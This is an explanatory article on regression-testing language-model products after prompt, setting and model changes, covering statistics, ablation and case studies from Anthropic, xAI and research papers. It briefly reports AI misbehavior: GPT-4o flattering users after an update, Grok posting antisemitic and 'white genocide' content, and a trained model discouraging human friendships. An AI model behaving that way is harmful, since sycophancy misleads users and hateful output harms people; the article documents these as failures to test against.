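# Behavioral regression testing for prompt and configuration changes to language-model products

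## What a release test for a language-model product has to decide

Behavioral regression testing is the practice of rerunning a set of checks on a software product after each change to find out whether the change made it behave worse. Programmers have long done this for ordinary software. Products built on large language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, which write text a fragment at a time by predicting what comes next) need it at least as much, but the ordinary methods only partly carry over, because an operator can change what such a product does without changing its program code, and the same question can get different answers even when nobody has changed the product.

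A release test has to determine whether a change altered the product's behavior by more than it usually varies from run to run and, if so, whether the new behavior is worse. Testers can answer the first question with enough data. The second also depends on what the makers want from the product, so people who agree about every measurement can still disagree about whether the behavior is worse.

### Where behavior can change

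Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) describes what happens when a user sends a message in Claude Code, the company's coding assistant. The program combines the message in one request with the conversation so far, the files in use, descriptions of the available tools, and the system prompt, which is text the product's operator places before every conversation to instruct the model. A server splits the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, adds a likely one to the text, and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that no request changes.

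An operator who wants different behavior can change the weights by choosing another model, or change what goes into the request. A new system prompt takes effect at the start of the next conversation. The request also carries settings such as reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, how many files it reads, and how often it checks itself before it answers. If a developer's request doesn't set an effort level, Anthropic applies the model's default, which differs between models. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5* points out that an application that never sets the level runs at medium on Opus 5.5, where Opus 5 had run at high. A developer who only meant to swap the model has therefore changed the effort level too.

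Many products also have safety classifiers, separate models that score a message or an action for danger and block or flag it if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more acceptable messages (over-blocking), and raising it lets through more messages the product should stop (under-blocking). A safeguard can also change which model replies. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks sent to Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8.

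A configuration change is any change to a product's behavior that doesn't change its code, whether through a prompt, a threshold, a default setting or the choice of model. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, adds the documents that a product searches for its answers, which can grow or become outdated while the code stays the same.

Some changes come from outside the operator's company. *AgentAssay* (2026) opens with the example of a support system that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after the provider has updated the model without notice. The figures are illustrative, not measured. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports an observed case in which a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day, and the next day's version failed a test for safe encoding. The paper suggests a silent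 change in the provider's infrastructure, but ordinary variation between runs would explain a single failure just as well. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends pinning, which means requesting a fixed model version where the provider offers one, so that the operator controls when an update happens.

### Why "expected equals actual" fails

A typical test of ordinary software runs a function on a stored input and fails if the result differs from a stored answer. Such tests still work for much of a language-model product. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides these products into an outer shell of conventional code, a middle layer that assembles prompts, and the model at the core. Behavior gets less predictable toward the core, and the paper recommends keeping the classical tests for the shell, where a date parser or a retry rule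 has one correct result.

The equality check breaks for two unrelated reasons. The first is that outputs vary. The model usually picks its next token partly at random, and in products that use tools, the timing of a tool's reply can also change what follows. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares this variation to flaky tests, which pass on one run and fail on the next with nothing changed in between.

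Suppose a test has 50 questions and an unchanged product passes each one 98% of the time, independently of the others. The product passes all 50 in only about 36% of runs (0.98 to the power 50). A team that blocked a release at the first failure would therefore block an unchanged product almost two times in three. Each of those blocks would be a false alarm, meaning a report of a change that is not there.

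A miss is a failure to report a real change. Suppose an edit to the system prompt lowers the product's pass rate on one of the 50 questions to 90%. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real change of a stated size. If the team asks the question once, the power is 10%. If the team asks it ten times and treats any failure as an alarm, power rises to about 65%, but the chance of a false alarm on an undamaged question also rises, from 2% to 18%. Better alarm rules and more data both improve this tradeoff. For a given amount of data, the minimum detectable effect is the smallest change the test detects with a stated power, usually 80%. The team will mostly miss changes much smaller than that.

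A second problem with comparing outputs to a stored answer is that a correct answer can be worded in several ways, which would be true even if the model gave the same output every time. "The museum opens at nine" and "Doors open at 9 a.m." are both right, but an equality check accepts only the stored one. Testers therefore check properties of the answer. Zhou gives the example of an assistant in clinical-trial software that answers questions about visit windows, the ranges of days in which a patient may attend. The test checks that the reply contains the correct numbers and conditions and ignores the wording. Ma and colleagues suggest giving a code-writing model 100 descriptions of a function that mean the same thing, and requiring working code at least 95% of the time. Where nobody can write the property down as a rule, such as whether a reply is polite or answers what the customer meant,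 teams often use a judge, a language model asked to grade an output or to choose between two.

Because outputs vary this much, one failed case is weak evidence of a regression, and an average over all cases can hide a serious one. *CASPER* (2026) builds on an earlier case study of toxicity detection that proposed reading results by slice. A slice is a group of similar test inputs whose results the team reports together, such as all questions about refunds. If the product starts failing on refunds, the average over a thousand mixed questions barely changes, but the drop is obvious in the refund slice.

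### When a difference is a regression

*AgentAssay* defines a regression as a statistically significant degradation in quality. This conflates statistical significance with practical importance. Statistical significance concerns how surprising the measured drop would be if nothing had changed, and it depends heavily on the amount of data. Given enough test cases, a loss of a tenth of a percentage point becomes significant even if no user would notice it. With only 20 cases, a fall from 18 passes to 15 is not statistically significant, though it might be disastrous.

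A more useful definition doesn't depend on the size of the test. A behavioral regression is a change in what the product does that makes it worse by a standard its makers accept. A new version that says "doors open" where the old one said "the museum opens" has changed, but it isn't worse by any sensible standard. If its replies leave out the opening hours, that is a regression, even if nobody has run enough tests to prove it.

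Many changes improve the product by one standard and worsen it by another. Lowering a classifier's threshold blocks more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones, and shortening an answer makes it quicker to read but more likely to omit an important caveat. To call such a change an improvement or a regression, someone has to decide how much of one benefit is worth giving up for a given gain in the other.

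Drift can make a product's results worse even when the product is unchanged. Zhou takes two kinds from the machine-learning literature. In data drift, the inputs change, as when a tax assistant tuned on questions from employees starts getting questions from landlords. In concept drift, the right answer changes, as when parliament alters the tax rate. On a dashboard, either kind can look like the effect of a recent prompt edit. Testers can tell drift from the effect of an edit by running the old and new versions on the same inputs over the same period, since drift lowers the results of both.

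### The usual order of checks

Suppose a bank wants to add a line to its chat assistant's system prompt, telling it to offer a human adviser when a customer sounds distressed. The bank first runs conventional tests, which take the least effort, to confirm that the new text reaches the model and that the surrounding code can still read the replies.

The team then runs its golden set, a fixed collection of inputs with agreed answers or properties, as it does after each change. In Zhou's scheme, any change to the model, prompt templates, retrieval method or documents starts a run automatically, and a bad report stops the release. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) stresses that these tests should exercise the whole conversational system, including document search and tool use, because a model that does well in isolation can fail inside the product. If the results drop, the team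 can try an ablation, which means removing one part, here the new line, and measuring again. A judge can also compare old and new replies side by side.

These are offline tests, run before release on stored inputs with no live users. Replay is also an offline test, in which the team feeds stored real conversations to the new version and records its answers. In a shadow run, the new version processes current traffic alongside the existing system, but nobody acts on the new version's output.

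The bank then tests the change live. In a staged release, it gives the change to a small share of traffic and widens that share if measurements stay acceptable. In an A/B test, it randomly assigns users to two arms, one with the old version and one with the new. A staged release mainly limits the harm from a bad change. An A/B test adds a fair comparison, because both arms draw on the same customer base in the same week and differ, apart from chance, only in the version they get. After full release, the bank monitors measures such as refusal rates and complaints, and periodically reruns the offline tests in case something shifts later.

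Errors do more harm the later they are caught in this sequence. One that the golden set catches wastes some computing time, but one that surfaces in the A/B test has already reached customers. Only live tests measure how customers react, though, so the earlier tests cannot replace them. Zhou's version is one practitioner's proposal, drawn partly from a single clinical research platform, and small products often lack the traffic for a useful A/B test. Passing every stage also doesn't guarantee that a release will behave well. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 passed its tests, but users soon noticed its sycophancy, meaning that it agreed with or flattered them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests.

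### A hard case: Claude Code's default effort

In February 2026 Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with reasoning effort set to high. Some users complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and that it used up their usage limits too quickly. On 4 March the company lowered the default to medium. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, gives the evidence for the decision. In internal tests, medium effort showed "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency for the majority of tasks". It also avoided the occasional very long waits. The release notes in Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) described medium as "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness".

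Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and to change, yet most people stayed on medium. On 7 April it reversed the decision and described the change as "the wrong tradeoff". (The reversal came in steps. The changelog entry for that day covers business and API customers, and Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026) lists the return to high for Pro and Max subscribers about two weeks later.)

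Whether the March change counted as a regression depended on how Anthropic weighed lower intelligence against shorter waits. It considered the change a reasonable trade on 4 March and a mistake on 7 April, though nothing in its account suggests that the measurements changed in between. The tests had correctly shown the direction of both effects, but Anthropic had misjudged how its users would weigh them.

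That reading may be too simple. Anthropic published no scores to support the word "slightly", and a result for "the majority of tasks" is compatible with a large loss on the minority of hard tasks that people remember. The complaints are also hard to interpret. From 26 March a separate bug was making Claude Code forgetful, and the company says it could not at first tell the early reports from normal variation in feedback. People who write in are also not a random sample of users. Most users kept medium, but they may have liked it or may never have looked at the setting.

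Better measurement would have helped with all of this, but somebody would still have had to choose how much quality to give up for speed. One way to make that choice explicit is a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the new version is worse than the old by no more than a margin fixed in advance. A team might decide, before seeing any results, to accept a loss of one point on its coding tasks in return for replies that come twice as fast. The test can show whether the loss stays within that margin, but not whether one point was the right margin, which depends on what users want. Anthropic later described a default as the level that matches what most people would want to spend on a task. That is a claim about preferences, which a set of coding problems does not measure.

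The label on a setting doesn't determine whether a change is acceptable either. Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, defaults to medium again, and Anthropic says that in its tests the model at medium matches or beats Opus 5 at high on coding and knowledge work. If so, users who move from Opus 5 at high to Opus 5.5 at medium lose no quality on those tasks. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic advises developers to step down to medium or low only after measuring that quality holds. That amounts to allowing a quality loss of about zero, and under that rule the results Anthropic already had in March would have been enough to stop the change.

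## Why a small edit to a system prompt can change unrelated behavior

When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort, it knew the change would make the product somewhat less intelligent. Nine days after reversing that decision, it added a seemingly harmless request for shorter messages to the system prompt. The request made the product worse at coding, and Anthropic withdrew it after four days.

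The usual explanation is that language models are sensitive to their prompts, which can mean three different things. Rewording a task without changing its meaning can change the results, as researchers have documented many times. A line written to change one behavior can also change another, as a few controlled studies have shown. Two lines that are harmless separately can also do harm together, though the evidence for this comes mostly from companies' accounts of their own incidents.

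### Rewording the same task

Researchers often show a model a few solved examples before each test question, separated by a character such as a comma or hash sign. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 separators without changing the questions or examples. On MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, the gap between the best and worst separators was 18 percentage points for a small Llama model, 29 for a small Gemma model and 46 for GPT-4o. A Llama model nearly nine times larger than the small one was no less sensitive to the choice of separator.

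These gaps exaggerate the effect of an ordinary edit because they compare the best of 30 characters with the worst. GPT-4o averaged 69% across the separators, with a standard deviation of about 9 points, so its 33% with a question mark was about four standard deviations below average. The models also date from 2024. Still, 9 points is a large variation for a change that carries no meaning, especially since release tests often have to detect drops of a few percent.

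Liu and Chu (2026) offer an explanation in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, based on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as it processes a prompt. They put the same questions into 12 templates with the same meaning and found that the hidden states of equivalent prompts moved further apart from layer to layer. In a small Llama model, the distance between the states of two equivalent prompts grew from almost zero to about 70. Image classifiers tend to do the opposite, bringing the states of similar pictures closer together.

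That distance limits how far the outputs can differ. To a first approximation, the change in the log probability of the next token can't exceed the distance between the two states multiplied by the steepness of the output at that point. But a high limit doesn't mean the change will be large, and the approximation is reliable only when the states are close together, which these are not. Liu and Chu's intervention is better evidence that the distance matters. When they made the two states identical at one layer, the outputs differed less. They tested models of at most four billion parameters, so the explanation may not apply to the much larger models in commercial products.

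Wording can also push results in a consistent direction. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, had three small models judge whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or leaves it open. They varied only the prompt, which emphasized support, contradiction or uncertainty in a way that is already close to an instruction. They report that prompts differ in both the direction and the size of their effect on judgments.

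### A line for one behavior that changes another

It is harder to show that adding a line to a prompt has a side effect than to show that rewording a prompt changes behavior. Adding a line also changes the prompt's wording, so researchers have to separate the effect of the line's meaning from the effect of its particular words.

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models with questions built on false stories, some of them from satirical websites. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. Some system prompts were neutral and others asked for brief answers, with several versions of each instruction. Asking for brief answers made models worse at resisting the misinformation. The effect was statistically significant in 11 of the 17 models, and the largest drop in resistance was about 20%.

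This happens because the shortest answer to the question about elite units is the name of a country, while a correct answer has to explain that the story is false. The researchers work for Giskard, a company that sells tests for such systems, and language models did the grading, although people checked samples of the grades. The design is still sound, and the result is relevant to anyone who adds a length instruction to a prompt.

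*A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of instruction. It takes the 12 styles that developers most often request, such as friendly, polite and concise, from 127 papers on conversational agents. Three models replied to the opening message of a conversation, once with a line requesting a style and once without it. A judge then picked which of the two replies showed more of each of the 12 styles, so a rate of 50% would mean the line made no difference. The judge picked the replies written under a request to be concise in only 25.6% of the comparisons on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness. Requests to be efficient also shortened the replies but lowered these rates less, to 37.8% on expertise and 33.8% on helpfulness.

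These win rates measure how a reply comes across to a small judge model, Qwen3-8B, not whether its content is right. Such judges may rate a reply as more expert because it is longer, which would inflate the penalty for brevity. The wider pattern is harder to explain by length alone. For example, asking one of the models for an engaging reply made the reply seem less impartial.

There is fairly good evidence that a single line in a system prompt can have side effects, at least when the line is about style, but weaker evidence that it can change unrelated behavior. Brevity and accuracy, for example, are related because they compete for space in a reply, and a careful editor might have foreseen the conflict.

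### How an instruction reaches beyond its subject

Unlike a rule written inside one function of an ordinary program, a line in a system prompt can affect behavior unrelated to its subject. Liu and Chu explain that each position in the text depends on everything before it. The system prompt comes before the whole conversation, so each of its lines can affect every token of every reply. Models learn in training to apply a line about refunds mainly to questions about refunds, but nothing in the format of the prompt enforces this.

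In May 2025, a user asked Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, to confirm a baseball player's salary. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, Grok replied with a passage about claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

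A length limit may also affect a model's later work, because the text the model writes becomes part of its input. The remarks a coding assistant makes while it works can serve as its notes, and a limit could remove useful notes along with the chatter. Anthropic says that the wordiness of its Opus 4.7 model makes it smarter on hard problems, but does not say that losing such notes caused the problem in Claude Code.

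Training can also link two behaviors, so that a request for one brings out the other. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, created such links on purpose by training a model on 1,000 invented documents about a fictitious character, mixed with ordinary web text. One character, Ducky, explained science like a playful rubber duck and also discouraged people from having human friends. After training, the model almost never showed either behavior by default. But when a system prompt asked only for the rubber-duck style, the model discouraged friendships in 45% of its replies to questions about friendship. For two other characters, the unmentioned behavior appeared in 47% and 56% of replies. With the same prompts, a model that had not seen the documents showed the unmentioned behavior in none of its replies.

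This is the clearest evidence that an instruction can bring out a behavior it doesn't mention, because the comparison isolates the cause. But the researchers deliberately created the link themselves. We don't know how many such links ordinary training text creates or how strong they are.

A line about tone may also change the character the model adopts, and with it the model's other habits. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied this by having three open models each play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each role. For every role they averaged the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it writes, and looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. That direction was nearly the same in all three models, with fantastical and theatrical characters at one end and roles such as reviewer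 and consultant at the other, close to the model's ordinary assistant character.

The researchers then altered the activations directly. Pushing the activations away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on other identities, and pushing harder often made the models sound mystical or theatrical. Lu and colleagues conclude that training steers a model toward the assistant character "but only loosely tethers" it there.

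If a single line about tone moved a model along this axis, it would change many behaviors at once. The study doesn't show that one line can do this, because its prompts assigned whole roles and its models were less capable than those in leading commercial products. Coding and how-to questions kept the models close to the assistant character, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature drew them away from it. A golden set full of practical questions could therefore miss a shift in character. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), which concerns changes to activations rather than prompts, states the rule that a side effect is only observable where the affected behavior can appear. Its tests therefore use six varied sets of prompts, including ambiguous and borderline harmful requests.

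### The Claude Code length limit

A change of character is a poor explanation for what happened to Claude Code, since the assistant character is most stable in coding. Opus 4.7 wrote more than its predecessor, and Anthropic started adjusting Claude Code to suit it a few weeks before releasing the model. Besides training the model to write less and changing how the product displays its thinking, the company added length limits to the system prompt. The new instructions were to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words", where a tool call is a step such as opening a file or running a command, and to limit final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail".

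Anthropic tested the length limits internally for several weeks, saw no regression in the evaluations it ran, and released them with Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026. It was already investigating complaints that Claude Code had become worse, and as part of that investigation it ran line-by-line ablations of the system prompt on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limits in its 20 April release.

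The earlier tests may have been accurate but lacked the kinds of work that the line harmed, in which case running them more often would not have revealed the problem. Or they may have included that work, but in too few cases to detect a drop of a few percent. Anthropic's account does not include the contents or size of either test set, so it is unclear which happened.

Anthropic doesn't explain whether the 3% drop is in percentage points or a share of the earlier score. A team that runs many evaluations should also expect a few scores to fall by chance, though chance is less likely here because the drop appeared in two models. It is unclear whether the drop was large enough to account for what users noticed, since two other faults had affected Claude Code in the preceding weeks. Customers on Opus 4.7 also received the new model and the new line on the same day, so they had never used that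 model without the line.

Anthropic wrote the limits for Opus 4.7, but they also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It has since told its engineers to restrict such text to the model it is meant for. It has also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep running ablations.

### The instructions xAI blamed in July 2025

xAI also used ablation, after a much more visible failure. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's account at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update to the code behind Grok's replies on X added a set of outdated instructions to its prompt. Grok began to post antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI disabled it after 16 hours.

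xAI identified three of the update's 11 new instructions as responsible. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another read "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third was to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging", without repeating information already in the post.

By xAI's account, these instructions made Grok put being engaging ahead of its core values in some cases and reinforce hate speech already in a thread, even though two of the lines look like ordinary style advice. An instruction to reflect a post's tone does little harm when the post is about gardening, but the tone of a hateful post is hard to reproduce without its content. A test on friendly posts would not have exposed the problem.

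xAI published no scores for any of the three lines, and it had an obvious interest in blaming old code over anything it had chosen to do. At about the same time it had also edited Grok's prompt deliberately. Fortune (2025) reported that the new text told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. The prompt that xAI published after the incident still contained an instruction of the second kind, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* pointed out in a skeptical report. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the deliberate edit contributed.

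The New York Times asked Grok political questions around the time of these edits. According to The Decoder, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right by 11 July, mainly on government and the economy, but its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. Even a broad instruction about politics had changed Grok's answers on some political topics much more than on others.

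### Lines that interact

Neither company's account proves that lines harmless on their own became harmful in combination. Anthropic says that its length limits hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", but it doesn't report testing the limits without those changes. Each of xAI's three lines may have done damage by itself.

The best measurements come from Cho and colleagues, who tried to repair side effects by asking for two styles at once. When they asked a Llama 3 model to be concise, its replies beat the neutral ones on conciseness 81% of the time. When they asked it to be concise and expert, that fell to 48%, so the request for expertise had cancelled the effect of the request for brevity. In another pair, the win rate on helpfulness fell to 29% when they asked for efficiency alone, rose to 60% when they asked for helpfulness alone, and reached 94.5% when they asked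 for both. For style at least, the effect of a pair of instructions can't be worked out from their separate effects. These results are a long way from showing that two harmless lines can make a product dangerous, or even noticeably worse.

Removing one line of a prompt at a time can miss some kinds of interaction between lines. Suppose, hypothetically, that a product scores 80 on a test with neither line A nor line B in its prompt.

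| How the lines interact | Neither line | Only A | Only B | Both lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm requires both lines | 80 | 80 | 80 | 77 |
| Either line is enough to cause the harm | 80 | 77 | 77 | 77 |
| B compensates for the harm from A | 80 | 77 | 80 | 80 |

If the score drops only when both lines are present, removing either one from the full prompt brings it back to 80, so the ablation reveals the problem. Adding each line separately to the old prompt before release would have missed it. If either line alone is enough to lower the score, removing one leaves it at 77 because the other remains, and the ablation wrongly suggests that both are harmless. If B compensates for A, removing A doesn't change the score. When someone later deletes B, the score falls to 77, and the team blames the deletion for a fault in A.

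To measure an interaction, a team adds the score with both lines to the score with neither, then subtracts the two scores with only one of the lines. The result is zero if the effects of the lines simply add up.

Testing each line of a 50-line prompt by removing it takes 50 removals, but testing every pair of lines takes 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225. On a test of 500 cases, the single removals take 25,000 replies and the pairs take another 612,500. Triples add 19,600 more combinations. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a team would expect two or three false alarms from the single removals and about 61 from the pairs. Measuring an interaction between two lines also requires four noisy scores, while measuring the effect of one line requires two. If the scores are independent and equally noisy, detecting an interaction takes twice as many cases per prompt as detecting a single-line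 effect of the same size.

A team can search for harmful lines and combinations without testing every pair. When it adds one line to a prompt of 49, only 49 pairs involve the new line, and those are the ones to check if the old prompt was working well. After an incident, a team can remove half of the lines, see whether the problem persists, and keep halving the lines that could be responsible, which isolates a single faulty line in about six rounds. This method fails when the problem requires two lines that fall into different halves, because removing either half makes it disappear. A team can also write a few hundred prompts that each contain a random half of the lines, and compare the average score with and without each line or pair. Every reply then provides evidence about all the lines, but a prompt missing half its instructions may not behave much like the real product.

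The result of removing a line depends on what counts as a line. Anthropic's addition contained two limits, one on remarks between tool calls and one on final responses, and removing them together can't show which one hurt coding performance. Every removal also changes the prompt's wording, which can move a score even when the meaning stays the same, as the separator experiments showed. A team can estimate the size of this effect by making a few edits that should not matter, such as rephrasing a line without changing its meaning. If those edits shift the score by two points, a two-point change after deleting an instruction is no evidence that the instruction had any effect.

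## What changes when the model is replaced and the prompt is kept

Teams usually develop a system prompt by trying it on one model, noticing what goes wrong and adding a line to correct it. After a few months, the prompt is fitted to that model's faults. If the team then switches to a more capable model, the product can get worse, because the prompt still corrects the old model's faults, which the new model may not have, and contains nothing to correct the new model's own faults.

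### How a prompt comes to fit one model

Some prompt instructions have a stronger effect on a new model because it follows them more strictly. Anthropic's April 2026 release announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, warns that prompts written for earlier models "can sometimes now produce unexpected results" because Opus 4.7 takes instructions literally, while earlier models interpreted them loosely or skipped parts. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Opus 4.7* therefore advises users to reread standing instructions such as "be brief". An instruction that made the old model leave out pleasantries might make the new one leave out caveats too.

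Other lines in a prompt are no longer needed once the model is replaced. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, older prompts often spell out every step because earlier models needed help staying on track, and the same detail can make GPT-5.5's answers mechanical. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's advice to start again from the smallest prompt that still does the job. Both companies have some interest in blaming the prompt when an upgrade disappoints, though telling customers that an upgrade takes extra work doesn't help sell it.

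A prompt can also leave out a requirement because the old model met it without being told to. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) followed individual requirements through three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. Performance on most of them held steady or improved between versions, but on 22.9% it got worse. It dropped by more than 20% on 5.9% of the requirements that the prompt didn't state, almost twice the rate for stated ones. For example, when the prompt didn't ask for output that was easy to skim, GPT-4o's August version was 48% less likely than its May version to produce it. Stating every requirement can also cause failures, because the models met each stated requirement less reliably as the list grew.

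Settings, like prompts, can be closely fitted to one model. Opus 4.7 splits text into tokens differently from Opus 4.6, and Anthropic says it can use up to 1.35 times as many tokens for the same text. A 1,000-token cap on a product's replies may therefore cut them off after about a quarter less text.

### The two-by-two design

To find out whether a change in behavior came from the model or the prompt, a team can test the old and new models, each with the old and new prompts, on the same cases in the same week. The pass rates below are invented.

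| | Old model, old prompt | Old model, new prompt | New model, old prompt | New model, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 80% | 78% | 76% | 86% |
| Product B | 80% | 74% | 92% | 86% |

In product A, changing only the model lowers the score by 4 points, and changing only the prompt lowers it by 2. If these effects added up, changing both would lower the score by 6 points, but the score rises by 6. The 12-point difference is the interaction between model and prompt, which arises here because the new prompt suits only the new model. In product B, the new model raises the score by 12 points, the new prompt lowers it by 6, and the two together raise it by 6, so the interaction is zero.

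If the team releases the new model and prompt together and measures only before and after, it sees a rise from 80% to 86% in either product. The effects of the model and the prompt are confounded, so the data can't separate them. The joint release was the best choice for product A, but product B would have scored 92% with the new model and the old prompt. The old model's score with the new prompt also matters, because a team that returns to the old model during an outage may forget to restore the old prompt.

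Sometimes the old model remains available only for a short time. In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe how their company, Tursio, moved a product that turns questions into database queries from one OpenAI model to another. OpenAI gave a year's notice before shutting down GPT-4-32k, but only three months for GPT-4.5-preview. With its old prompts, the product passed 100% of Tursio's tests on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Among other faults, GPT-4.1 failed to sort results by date when a question asked about change "over time". Tursio rewrote the prompts with more explicit rules, and the product then passed every test on GPT-4.1.

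Tripathi and colleagues don't report how the new prompts did on GPT-4-32k, so their results can't show whether the rewriting suited GPT-4.1 in particular or improved the prompts in general. The two perfect scores also overstate how well the prompts work. The company revised prompts and reran the tests until everything passed, and the old prompts had probably gone through something similar. A different model would then probably fail a few tests even if it were just as good on new questions. Test cases that nobody used for tuning would give a fairer comparison.

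### A measured interaction

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, ran the same two prompts on successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. The models graded a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted how often the grade exactly matched a human's. One prompt asked for the grade directly. The other asked the model to rate how well the passage answered a set of questions, and the grade was derived from those ratings.

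When the researchers replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini, exact matches fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with the direct prompt but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with the question-based one. The effect of changing the model therefore differed by about 26 points between the prompts, enough to reverse which prompt was better. A second set of queries showed the same pattern, with a smaller gain for the question-based prompt. Neither prompt was rewritten for GPT-5 mini, so a third might have done better than both, but a team limited to these two would have done best to keep the old model and the direct prompt.

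The fall in exact matches overstates how much worse the new model is at grading. With the direct prompt, the correlation with human grades fell only from 0.61 to 0.56, and on the second set of queries it barely changed. GPT-5 mini ordered the passages almost as well as its predecessor but used the scale differently. The switch would do little harm to a search engine that sorts by grade, but it might greatly change the results of one that shows only passages graded 3.

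Smaller updates had smaller effects. From Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, the exact-match score changed by less than two points with either prompt on either set of queries.

### Three changes in Claude Code on one day

Anthropic raised the default reasoning effort in Claude Code to a new level called xhigh on the same day that it added Opus 4.7 and the length limits. A customer who moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 with the default settings could compare only two of the eight possible combinations of these three changes. The effects probably worked against each other, since a better model and more effort tend to improve code and the length limits made it worse. Coding could therefore have improved overall despite the harm from the limits.

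Anthropic's later ablation amounts to a two-by-two design, because it covered both models. Both dropped 3%, so the interaction between model and prompt was close to zero on that evaluation. The limits seem to have done harm by themselves, not because of how Opus 4.7 in particular interpreted them. This is a little surprising, since Opus 4.7 supposedly follows instructions more literally, though a rounded figure from one evaluation could hide a modest difference. If the evaluation is a fair guide, Anthropic could have found the problem on Opus 4.6 alone, before the new model was ready.

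### Regressions in generated code

*ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) is a tool that compares the Python code written by a current model and a possible replacement. Each model writes ten solutions to each task. The tool checks correctness with unit tests, which run the code on known inputs, and uses conventional code-analysis programs to look for faults such as syntax errors and duplication. When both models solve a task correctly, it also measures running time and memory use.

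The researchers studied fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), merging (combining the weights of several models) and new releases. They used 164 short algorithmic problems from HumanEval+ and 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks that require software libraries. The table gives some of the results in percentage points of all tasks. Positive numbers are improvements.

| Update | Test set | Correct code | Syntax errors | Missing imports or declarations |
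|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, fine-tuned on Kotlin code | HumanEval+ | +2.0 | −12.9 | −1.9 |
| | BigCodeBench | +3.4 | −0.7 | +3.4 |
| CodeLlama, merged with Llama 2 | HumanEval+ | −18.7 | −9.0 | +3.5 |
| | BigCodeBench | +6.7 | −30.8 | +2.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o | HumanEval+ | +4.2 | −0.1 | −10.7 |
| | BigCodeBench | −12.2 | −2.6 | −51.6 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4o mini | HumanEval+ | +3.5 | +0.6 | +10.6 |
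| | BigCodeBench | +11.4 | −0.3 | +28.3 |

Training CodeLlama on Kotlin made its Python code more prone to syntax errors. Merging CodeLlama with a general-purpose model harmed it more, but merging DeepSeek-Coder with two other coding models raised its correctness on HumanEval+ by 26 points. Switching to GPT-4o improved results on algorithmic problems and worsened them on library tasks, so a team that tested only algorithmic problems would have seen an improvement.

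ReCatcher gives both models the same default prompt, so it can't distinguish lost ability from a poor fit between model and prompt. GPT-4o's 51.6-point loss on missing imports may be a case of poor fit. Perhaps the model often left out import lines as if they were already in the file. If so, a sentence in the prompt asking for a complete program would recover much of the loss. Abbassi and colleagues instead point to the range of libraries the tasks require, and they didn't try a second prompt.

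GPT-4o mini's code ran significantly slower than GPT-4o's on 80% of the HumanEval+ tasks and faster on fewer than 1%. Some of the difference may be measurement error, since the researchers found that even identical programs sometimes gave different timings. Filtering out equivalent programs barely changed their results, but a difference in machine load between the two runs could still make one model's code look slower on most tasks.

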